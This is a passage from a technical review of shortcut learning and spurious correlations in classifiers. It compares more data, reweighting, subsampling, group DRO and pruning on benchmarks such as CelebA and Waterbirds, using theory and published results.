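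The result changes with regularization, a penalty on large weights that developers use to reduce variance. The penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. For example, a core feature and a spurious feature might each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the correlation of two yes-or-no features that agree 95% of the time. The correct weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With a penalty of strength 0.1 and unlimited data, the weights are 0.73 and 0.23. Halving the penalty three times reduces the weight on the spurious feature to 0.15, then 0.09, then 0.05.

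Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, when there is enough data relative to the number of input variables, the penalty that minimizes average test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the shortcut.

Large models behave as if they had a penalty even when the developer sets none. Bombari and Mondelli show this for a random-features model, a simplified neural network that trains only its last layer. When it has many more parameters than training examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of

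effective penalty ≈ c × (number of input variables / n) + (a term for any penalty the developer sets)

Here n is the number of training examples and c depends on the network's activation function. The first term halves each time the data doubles. If it is the only penalty, eight times as much data would reduce the weight on the spurious feature from about 0.23 to 0.05 in the two-feature case above. The second term doesn't shrink with n, so with a fixed penalty the model would still rely somewhat on the spurious feature.

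This theoretical argument for more data in the same proportions assumes that the spurious feature is redundant and that the network's first layer is fixed, whereas real networks learn their features during training. Bombari and Mondelli's two-layer networks still relied on the shortcut with almost no penalty, on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, as the theory would predict for large models. They did not test how much data would have removed that reliance.

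### Memorizing the exceptions

On CelebA, ERM fails on blond men even with 162,770 training pictures. By the reasoning above, enough data should prevent this failure, because gender adds little to what the hair itself shows. In their 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to how large models fit a finite training set.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" reports experiments with networks of different widths, trained on CelebA with the examples reweighted so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network could not fit all the training pictures, and its worst-group test error was 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training picture and had lower average test error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and models that fitted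 all the training data had at least 42.4%. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

The proposed explanation is that training favours the general rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorize. In the bird example with 1,000 training pictures, a model that follows the background must memorize 50 exceptions, and one that follows the shape must memorize 100, so training should favour the background. Doubling the data in the same proportions doubles these numbers to 100 and 200, so the background still leaves fewer exceptions. If the shape is right 99% of the time, it leaves only 10 exceptions in 1,000 pictures, and the model should follow the shape.

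Sagawa, Raghunathan and their co-authors made this precise in a linear toy model. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features that carry no information about the label. When N is large, each example's noise is almost unique, so the model can memorize an example by putting weight on its noise pattern, with hardly any effect on other predictions. Among all the models that fit the training data, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the one with the smallest weights relative to its margin, the distance by which it gets the training examples right. For a fixed noise level and a fixed margin, the researchers prove two bounds on the sum of squared weights:

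- some model that uses only the spurious feature and memorized noise needs at most a + b × n_min
- every model that uses only the core feature and memorized noise needs at least c × n

n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number of examples, and a, b and c are constants. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the first sum is smaller and the model relies on the shortcut. Adding data in the same proportions multiplies n_min and n by the same factor, so the first sum stays smaller. Reweighting doesn't help either, because in this setting it converges to the same solution as ERM.

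The full theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds when N is large enough. Without noise features, the reweighted model's error stays below one quarter in a comparable setting with unlimited data. However, the theorem applies only when at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the spurious feature has almost no noise. Blond men make up about one in 117 examples in CelebA, which is above that limit, so the theorem proves that the mechanism is possible but not that it operates there.

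The simulations cover milder conditions. With 10% minority examples and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models had about 55%. Large models did better than small ones when the spurious feature was uninformative or when the majority and minority were equal in size. Large models were also no longer at a disadvantage when the spurious feature was less informative than the core feature.

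The simulations always used 3,000 training points, so they don't directly test growth in the same proportions. If the data grows but the model stays the same size, the model eventually can't memorize every exception. Whether that helps depends on the training objective. Small models did well only with reweighting, because under ERM, errors on a small group add little to the average loss.

### How much the majority data was worth

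Sagawa, Raghunathan and their co-authors then tried subsampling, which leaves fewer majority exceptions for a model using the core feature to memorize. On CelebA they kept all 1,387 blond men and the same number from each of the other groups, 3.4% of the training pictures in total. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

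This comparison changes both the size of the network and the training method, so a comparison between large networks is more direct. Reweighting all 162,770 pictures gave a worst-group error above 60%, while training on about 5,500 of them gave 15.1%. Hair colour must therefore be learnable from a few thousand pictures. A shortage of pictures of blond men can't fully explain the original failure, because the successful network had no more of them.

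Later experiments support parts of this account. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on new examples from those groups. The drop was especially steep when the spurious feature was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity.

But a larger majority share isn't always harmful. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes an artificial task in which a model must decide whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even. A shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. Raising the share of examples on which this shortcut works from 50% to 90% made sufficiently large models more likely to learn the real rule. The proposed reason is that the model quickly fits the majority, which then has almost no influence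 on further training, so the remaining errors on the minority push the model towards the real rule. It is unclear how often this happens outside such tasks, and the experiment varied the groups' shares rather than the amount of data.

### Why fresh data may not be enough

Memorization can't explain a failure if the model never trains on the same example twice. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a small neural network that receives new examples at every training step. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, a relation called XOR. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a minority of examples. The XOR rule is always right, so the classifier with the best average accuracy would use it.

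The network nevertheless learns the shortcut first, because a single input is an easier pattern than a relation between two. It soon classifies the majority correctly and with high confidence, so majority examples produce only small corrections. The network would have learned the XOR rule from these same corrections, so it almost stops learning that rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the minority's share is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

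The proof covers a limited training period and requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The prospects are better when the share stays constant. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the network began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps of 5,000 new examples each, or about 2.5 million in total, and eventually classified both groups perfectly.

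LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive an approximate growth rate for the core feature in a simplified version with a single neuron:

growth rate = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here λ is the minority's share of the data, and the rate is about 0.28 when λ is 5%, 0.09 when it is 1% and 0.014 when it is 0.1%. The core feature would therefore need about three times as much data to overtake the shortcut with a 1% minority as with a 5% minority, and about 20 times as much with a 0.1% minority. More data in the same proportions does eventually work in this model, but the amount needed depends heavily on the minority's share.

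### A limit that applies to any training method

These results concern particular models and training methods. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked how well any method could do with a given number of majority and minority examples. They measured *excess risk* on an equal mix of the two groups, which is the error above that of the best possible classifier on this mix. They derived a lower bound on the *minimax* excess risk, which is what the best method achieves on the hardest problem that satisfies their assumptions.

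The bound depends on how much the two groups' inputs overlap. The overlap τ is 1 if both groups have the same distribution of inputs, and 0 if no input could come from both. For n_min minority and n_maj majority examples,

minimax excess risk ≥ 1 / (200 × (n_min × (2 − τ) + n_maj × τ)^(1/3))

With no overlap, n_maj drops out of the formula, so extra majority examples don't lower the bound. Halving it takes eight times as many minority examples because of the cube root. For example, if all the majority's inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and all the minority's between 0.5 and 1, perfect knowledge of the lower half is little help with the upper half. With full overlap, the bound depends only on the total number of examples.

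The table shows how far the bound falls when a developer starts with 19,000 majority and 1,000 minority training examples and doubles one group or both.

| Overlap τ | Majority doubled (19,000 more) | Minority doubled (1,000 more) | Both doubled (20,000 more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 16% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 21% |

Adding data in the same proportions lowers the bound by the same amount regardless of the overlap. The overlap determines how much of that reduction comes from each group's examples. At zero overlap, the developer collects 20,000 examples, but the entire reduction comes from 1,000 of them. Even at an overlap of 0.5, each minority example lowers the bound as much as three majority examples.

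A lower bound can fall without any method improving, so Chatterji and colleagues also prove an upper bound for one simple method. It discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal, divides the range of inputs into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predicts the most common label in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3). With little overlap, this matches the lower bound except for the constant, so no method can improve on this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With high overlap, a method that keeps the majority data might do much better.

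The assumptions limit what the result means in practice:

- *Both groups follow the same rule.* The probability of each label given the input must not depend on the group. This is reasonable for men and women in CelebA if the hair in the picture determines the label. It fails in the bird example when the groups are pictures where the background matches the label and pictures where it doesn't. An unclear bird on water is probably a waterbird overall, but in the second group it is always a landbird.
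- *The input is a single number, and the rule changes smoothly with it.* Chatterji and his co-authors expect the analysis to extend to more dimensions, but the eightfold figure comes from the one-dimensional case.
- *The problem is the hardest one allowed.* A method that exploits additional structure, such as knowledge of which features are spurious, could do better.

The bound is also too small to predict actual error rates. With 1,000 minority examples and no overlap, it guarantees an excess risk of only 0.04 percentage points. The bound is useful for how it changes with the number of examples from each group.

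Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto prove a similar bound for the case where the minority is one of the classes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of majority examples at all, because choosing between the classes requires estimating how likely an input is under each one. They tested this case on pictures of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and using 80% of them for training. They gave more weight to the rarer class when training their networks.

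Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both at the original ratio of five cats to one dog did less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. So adding data in the same proportions helped, but mainly because one in six of the new pictures showed a dog. The experiment doesn't show whether ERM would have gained as much, and the cat-and-dog task has no deliberately planted shortcut.

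### Census data: a much larger survey with a wider gap

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared two models that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. One used 49,531 records from a 1994 survey, and the other about 1.6 million from a 2018 survey, 32 times as many. The table gives each model's true positive rate, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom it correctly identifies.

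| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | about 1.6 million |
| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The researchers conclude that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce disparities. The figures support this as a warning, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the two datasets come from different surveys, 24 years apart, with different variables. The income threshold also stayed at $50,000, which about 24% of people exceeded in 1994, compared with about 37% in the 2018 data. A model tends to identify a larger share of high earners when they are more common, so this change alone could have raised both true positive rates. It could also explain part of the fall in overall accuracy, since always predicting a low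 income is right less often in the later data.

Whether the extra data helped also depends on the measure. The gap grew by 3.3 points, but the true positive rate for Black people rose by 5.2 points. This is an improvement if the goal is to raise the worst group's own result, but not if the goal is equal treatment.

Ding and colleagues attribute the persistent gap partly to noise, since the recorded variables don't fully determine a person's income. High incomes are also more common in some groups than in others. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't both give accurate probabilities in every group and have equal error rates across groups. The researchers suspect that a well-tuned model of the kind they used is already close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks. If so, more records would reduce variance very little. This fits Chen and colleagues' extrapolation from the older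 census data, in which the share of high earners the model missed still differed between groups even with unlimited data.

They contrast this with tasks such as image recognition, where the best possible error is close to zero and larger, more representative datasets should eventually remove the disparities. But the XOR results show that even when the best possible error is zero, a network can keep following the shortcut for a very long time if the minority's share is small.

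### When growth in the same proportions works

More data of the same kind is most likely to help when the group's error is mostly variance and the core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does. One experiment by Zhou and colleagues seems to meet both conditions. They trained models on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label, with a strength that varied between training environments, and tested them on digits with a different relation between colour and label. Increasing the training set from 500 to 2,000 digits raised the accuracy of ERM from 69% to 90%. A model that saw only grey digits, and so couldn't use colour, improved from 82% to 93%. The gap between the two, which colour might explain, shrank from 13 points to 3.

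The grey model's improvement shows that part of the original error was ordinary variance in recognizing digits. The rest of ERM's gain suggests that it relied less on colour as it got better at recognizing shapes. But the correlation varied between environments, so colour was a less dependable clue than it would be in data from a single, unchanging source.

A developer can run a similar comparison before collecting more data. For the birds, the developer would train one model on pictures with the background painted out and another on the backgrounds alone, then compare their average accuracy on held-out data with the usual proportions. If the bird-only model is more accurate, the data already favours the core feature, and more of it will probably help. If the background-only model is more accurate and the bird-only model has stopped improving, more data in the same proportions will probably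 strengthen the model's reliance on the shortcut.

The hardest case to judge is when the shape model is less accurate than the background model but still improving. Suppose the shape model's error is 10% with 10,000 pictures and falls towards zero as a power law with exponent −0.3, while the background model's error stays at 5%. The shape model would overtake the background model at about 100,000 pictures. In the simplified example with two clues, the best classifier would then switch from background to shape, and its accuracy on the conflicting pictures would jump from 0% to about 95%. The worst group's learning curve would be flat until then, so a developer who relied on it alone would stop collecting data too early. A real network would probably change more gradually, since it can use the shape in clear pictures and the background in unclear ones.

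Even when adding data in the same proportions helps the worst-performing group, it is an inefficient way to get minority examples. At CelebA's proportions, a developer would have to collect and label about 116 pictures from the other groups for each new picture of a blond man.

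## When discarding or reweighting majority examples works better

A developer whose model fails on blond men usually has plenty of pictures of everyone else. Discarding or downweighting some of those pictures requires no new data and often raises worst-group accuracy. On some benchmarks, training on a few percent of the data works better for the worst group than training on all of it.

### How the methods work

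Suppose the training data has n examples in m groups, with n_g examples in group g. Let L_g be the model's average loss on the training examples from group g. The main methods differ in how they combine these losses into one number to minimize:

- ERM minimizes the sum of (n_g / n) × L_g
- group reweighting minimizes the sum of (1 / m) × L_g
- group DRO minimizes the largest L_g

In CelebA, pictures of blond men get 0.85% of the total weight under ERM and 25% under group reweighting. Developers often implement reweighting by sampling a group at random, with equal probability, and then sampling an example from that group. Over as many draws as CelebA has training pictures, each picture of a blond man comes up about 29 times on average, and each picture of a non-blond woman about 0.6 times.

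Group subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding data. The developer counts the smallest group, keeps that many randomly chosen examples from every group, discards the rest, and trains with ERM. For CelebA, this leaves 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the training set.

Both methods require a group label for every training example. Simpler versions balance only the classes, so they need only class labels. The table shows how subsampling changes CelebA in each case.

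| | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Share of women who are blond | Share of men who are blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 22,880 | 1,387 | 71,629 | 66,874 | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Class subsampling | 22,880 | 1,387 | about 12,550 | about 11,717 | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| Group subsampling | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 | 50% | 50% |

Class subsampling makes blond people as common as non-blond people, but gender still predicts hair colour. Group subsampling removes that correlation.

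Group DRO, or group distributionally robust optimization, keeps all the data and adjusts the groups' weights during training. The 2019 version by Sagawa and colleagues works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
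4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 2.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After ten examples from each group, the weights are 86% and 14%. As the model improves on the first group, that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing.

Group reweighting uses fixed weights that depend only on group size, so it can overemphasize a small group that is easy to learn. Sagawa and her co-authors found that group reweighting scored 64.8% on the worst group of MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. They also constructed an example in which group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights give 1.0.

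Group DRO can fail when a network fits its training data perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to prioritize. With default settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as ERM. When training stopped early, before the network could fit every picture, group DRO scored 88.3% and ERM 25.0%.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, even with a strong penalty on large weights. Sagawa and her co-authors therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

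### A comparison on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with ERM on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They also included Just Train Twice, which trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong many times over. For each method and benchmark, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and ran each five times. They chose the best settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set of labeled examples held out for this purpose.

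The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in percent. The last column shows the average when the researchers instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
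| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group subsampling beat ERM by 5.3 points on average, even though, judging by the group counts, it used only 3.4% of CelebA, 4.7% of Waterbirds, 4.4% of MultiNLI and 19% of CivilComments. A pass through its training data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for ERM. Group DRO had the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, it averaged 81.3% and group subsampling averaged 82.2%.

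MultiNLI also gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Its three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs and is nearly the same as ERM. Yet it scored 2.7 points lower, so a difference of that size between two methods may mean little. The researchers found significant differences among the methods that use group labels only on MultiNLI, where group DRO was better, and among the other methods only on CivilComments, where class subsampling was worse.

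Class subsampling discards most of the data (70% on CelebA and 77% on CivilComments) and leaves much of the spurious correlation in place. This is a more likely reason for its poor results than the one Idrissi and his co-authors suggest, which is that it may happen to discard most of a small group. The smallest groups in CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments all belong to the smaller class, which loses no examples.

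Discarding data can also look far more valuable than it is when compared with a poorly tuned ERM model. Idrissi and colleagues measured 79.7% for ERM on CelebA, so group subsampling gained only 6 points. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 41.1% for ERM with default settings, and 47.8% after a search over penalty strength and training length. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, which may explain part of the difference.

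### The importance of group labels for validation

Without group labels in the validation set, every method lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points on average. The settings that give the best average accuracy are often poor for the worst group, and a developer without group labels can't see this.

Group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. Plain ERM averaged 73.5% with group labels in the validation set, while the best method averaged 68.4% with group labels only in the training set. A developer who has only a few group labels should therefore use them for validation first.

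Group subsampling was the least sensitive to settings. When the researchers allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, group reweighting lost 12.0 points and group subsampling lost 1.5. This fits the earlier finding that a large network can fit every reweighted example and still follow the shortcut.

Idrissi and his co-authors argue that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because training stops before the model has seen every majority example. They calculate that their best reweighted CelebA model had seen 44% of the majority pictures after three passes. But their formula gives 44% after one pass and about 83% after three, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

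### Does this refute the advice to collect more data?

The results partly support Idrissi et al.'s doubts about collecting more data. On CelebA, ERM did worse on the worst group when trained on all the data than on a balanced 3.4% of it, so adding the other 157,222 pictures hurt its performance on that group. Adding more majority pictures would probably not help ERM either.

But the study only discarded data that had already been collected. The balanced subset contains 1,387 blond men because the developers of CelebA had collected and labeled 162,770 pictures. If they had stopped at 5,548 pictures in the same proportions, they would have had about 47 blond men. The experiment shows that most of the majority pictures are unnecessary once the blond men have been found, but it doesn't show that a smaller collection would have been enough.

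The results also provide little evidence about the value of additional minority examples. The smallest group determines the size of the balanced subset, so each new picture of a blond man would let the developer keep three more pictures that subsampling would otherwise discard. Doubling CelebA in the same proportions would double the balanced subset to about 11,100 pictures. Idrissi and colleagues did not test whether either change would raise worst-group accuracy.

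On MultiNLI, the majority examples were clearly useful. Group DRO kept all of them and scored 78.0%, 9.1 points more than group subsampling. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn much more than the link between negation and contradiction to do well on average. Group subsampling breaks that link, but it leaves only 9,126 pairs for learning everything else. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing may work only when the spurious correlation affects most of the data.

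They also note that their benchmarks "seem solvable with small data". They write that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods fail to make good use of all the data. If the tasks are too easy, the success of small balanced subsets may not carry over to harder problems. All the models had already learned general features from large collections of pictures or text, which probably helps explain how 224 pictures could be enough for Waterbirds.

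### How extra majority examples move the boundary

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain geometrically why majority examples can do harm. They study linear classifiers on training data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With the usual loss, long training leads to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. With only one input variable, this boundary is halfway between the two classes' closest examples, and no other example affects it.

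Suppose both classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with the majority centred at −4 and the minority at +4. The best boundary for the worst class is then 0. The most extreme of 10,000 normally distributed values lies on average 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 lies 2.51 from it. The majority therefore reaches to about −0.15 and the minority to about 1.49:

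boundary = (−0.15 + 1.49) / 2 = 0.67

The boundary has moved towards the minority because the larger class is more likely to contain very unusual examples. The next table shows results for other numbers of examples. The error is the minority's error rate when the boundary is at its average position.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Average boundary | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (after discarding 9,900) | 100 | 0 | 0.003% |
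| 10,000 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.03% |

The errors are tiny because a boundary can separate so many examples only if the classes are far apart. But the minority's error is about 14 times as high with 10,000 majority examples as with 100, and about 35 times as high with 100,000. Increasing both classes tenfold, from 10,000 and 100 examples to 100,000 and 1,000, helps only a little because the distance to the most extreme example grows very slowly.

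The effect disappears when the distributions have no tails. Suppose the majority is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the minority between 0 and 1. With 10,000 majority examples, the closest is about 0.0001 from 0 and none can be past it, so extra majority examples can't push the boundary any further. The closest minority example is on average about 0.01 from 0, which puts the boundary at about 0.005 and the minority's error at 0.5%. Discarding 9,900 majority examples moves the boundary to 0 on average but makes it vary more from sample to sample. The error of whichever class does worse still averages 0.5%, so discarding doesn't help.

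When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the boundary tilts towards the shortcut instead of shifting. Suppose the landbirds on land form a large cloud of points and the landbirds on water form a small one nearby. If the large cloud extends far enough, it covers the small one, and the rare examples no longer affect the boundary. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and their co-authors prove that the classifier then approaches the one that training without the minority groups would produce. Roughly, this happens when the majority reaches further than the minority by more than the distance between their centres. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, both normally distributed, the difference in reach is about 1.34 standard deviations.

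They then tested discarding on real images by taking networks trained on all of Waterbirds or CelebA and retraining only the last layer, a linear classifier, on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. The results were similar when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four. Histograms of the main features showed tails, so the researchers suggest that the mechanism might contribute to subsampling's success.

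This experiment discarded majority pictures only at the last step. The features came from networks trained on the full datasets, so majority pictures had already helped shape them. The features ERM learned were evidently good enough to classify the worst group well, and the main problem was how the last layer used them.

### When discarding data makes things worse

One drawback of discarding data is that the model learns from fewer examples. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) analyzed this trade-off for two groups with the same distribution of inputs but possibly different rules linking inputs to outputs. They studied regression, where the output is a number, using a random-features model like Bombari and Mondelli's.

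A simpler case shows the main effect. Suppose the correct coefficients are β₀ for the minority and β₁ for the majority, which makes up 80% of the data. The inputs don't reveal the group, so a linear model has to use the same coefficients for both. With enough data, ERM settles on the weighted average 0.8 × β₁ + 0.2 × β₀. If D is the distance between the two sets of coefficients, the model's squared distance from the minority's rule is

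(0.8 × D)² = 0.64 × D²

Subsampling to equal group sizes would reduce the squared bias to 0.25 × D², but it would leave only 40% of the data, so the variance would be higher. If the groups follow the same rule, D is zero and there is no bias to remove, so subsampling only increases the variance.

In their model, Maity et al. also found that subsampling helped most when the two rules were very different. When the rules were similar, it made little difference, and for larger networks it did slightly worse than ERM.

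This is consistent with the CelebA results, even though blond hair looks much the same on men and women. In the model, groups with the same rule also have the same inputs, so majority examples are as informative about the minority as the minority's own examples. In CelebA, the groups look different and the training data contains a shortcut that distinguishes them. Under the earlier minimax bound, majority examples are also more useful when the groups' inputs overlap.

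A developer can separate the effect of balance from the effect of having less data by comparing a balanced subset with a random subset of the same size. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this on ten benchmarks in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using 40% of the training data. Some groups were too small for full balance, so they made the groups as equal as possible. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the balanced subset on seven benchmarks, including Waterbirds (83.3% versus 58.2%). It was lower on CivilComments (72.0% versus 77.4%), MultiNLI (57.6% versus 60.5%) and a set of photographs with misleading backgrounds (40.0% versus 44.0%).

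The result for CivilComments conflicts with the 10.5-point gain that Idrissi and colleagues found. Their ERM model scored 61.3% when trained on all the data, while the model here scored 77.4% when trained on a random 40% of the data. The two studies probably defined the groups or tuned the models differently.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports a comparison that also includes the full dataset. It covers Waterbirds, handwritten digits with misleading colours, and two sets of photographs with misleading backgrounds, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Every model except those in the second row was trained with class balancing.

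| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| All, with groups balanced | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Group-balanced 10% | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

Keeping a random 10% of the examples lowered worst-group accuracy on every benchmark, by 7 to 55 points. Balancing the groups without changing the number of examples then raised it by 4 to 70 points. On MetaShift, balancing raised it by less than losing data had lowered it, although the net difference of 3 points is within the variation between runs.

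In the coloured digits dataset, only 0.5% of the examples contradict the colour shortcut. The balanced 10% scored about 10 points lower than balancing with all the data, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points. When the smallest group has only a few examples, a balanced subset may be too small or too dependent on which examples it contains. Reweighting or group DRO, with early stopping or a strong penalty, is then a safer first choice.

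Balancing the wrong groups can also lower worst-group accuracy, as Alloula and colleagues found for both resampling and group DRO.

### Choosing which examples to discard

Group subsampling chooses examples at random within each group and aims for groups of equal size. Researchers studying pruning, which means removing training examples that seem unnecessary, have recently questioned both choices. Developers mostly prune to save computing time, and they usually judge the result by average accuracy. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) showed in *DRoP* that this can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 equally common classes, one pruning method had among the best average accuracy but removed entire classes when it kept only 10% of the data.

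Their alternative keeps more examples from the classes that are hardest to learn. It trains a model on all the data, measures each class's error on held-out examples, and keeps a share of each class in proportion to its error. Suppose two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 40%, and the developer wants to keep half of the data. The method keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, chosen at random within each class.

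On CIFAR-100, discarding half of the data in this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Reweighting the full dataset by the same error rates raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. The original classes were already equal in size, so class balancing can't explain the improvement.

The researchers explain this with two equally common, normally distributed classes, one twice as spread out as the other. The boundary with the best average accuracy gives error rates of 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one. With half as many examples of the narrow class, the best boundary gives 9.1% for both. The average error on the original mix rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%. In this example, the method moves the boundary so that more of the errors fall in the narrow class, without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

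Another approach is to remove the particular examples that teach the model the shortcut, as *Better than Balancing* proposed in 2023. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that these examples can be few. They drew a line through 100 training pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They then tested whether the model would mistake pictures of another class for this one when those pictures contained the line. The model relied heavily on the line when the 100 pictures were the hardest to recognize without it, but hardly at all when they were easy. This is because the line can make a hard picture much easier to recognize but helps little with an easy one.

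This approach requires no group labels and can work where group balancing is impossible. In one experiment, the model had to tell men from women in CelebA. Some of the men but none of the women in the training set wore glasses, so the model learned to associate glasses with men. A developer can't match the size of a group with no examples, but can remove the pictures of men with glasses that encourage the shortcut.

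Difficulty scores can be misleading when a shortcut is present. A common score measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels early in training. Waterbirds on land get high scores partly because of their backgrounds, even if the birds are easy to recognize. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the 40% of examples with the highest scores raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 58.2% with random selection to 74.6%. On CelebA, the same rule lowered it from 58.9% to 38.3%, while keeping the lowest-scoring 40% raised it to 79.0%. On small subsets of Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random, even though the groups were equally balanced. Mislabeled or very unusual pictures can get the highest scores.

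Fazla and Hashemi try to solve this by measuring the difficulty of the shortcut and the core feature separately. They first train a network that gives more and more weight to the examples it already gets right, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. They then train a second network to correct the first, which pushes the second towards the core feature. When choosing which examples to keep, they start with those on which the shortcut network does badly, since these tend to come from the minority. They fill the remaining places according to how difficult examples are for the second network.

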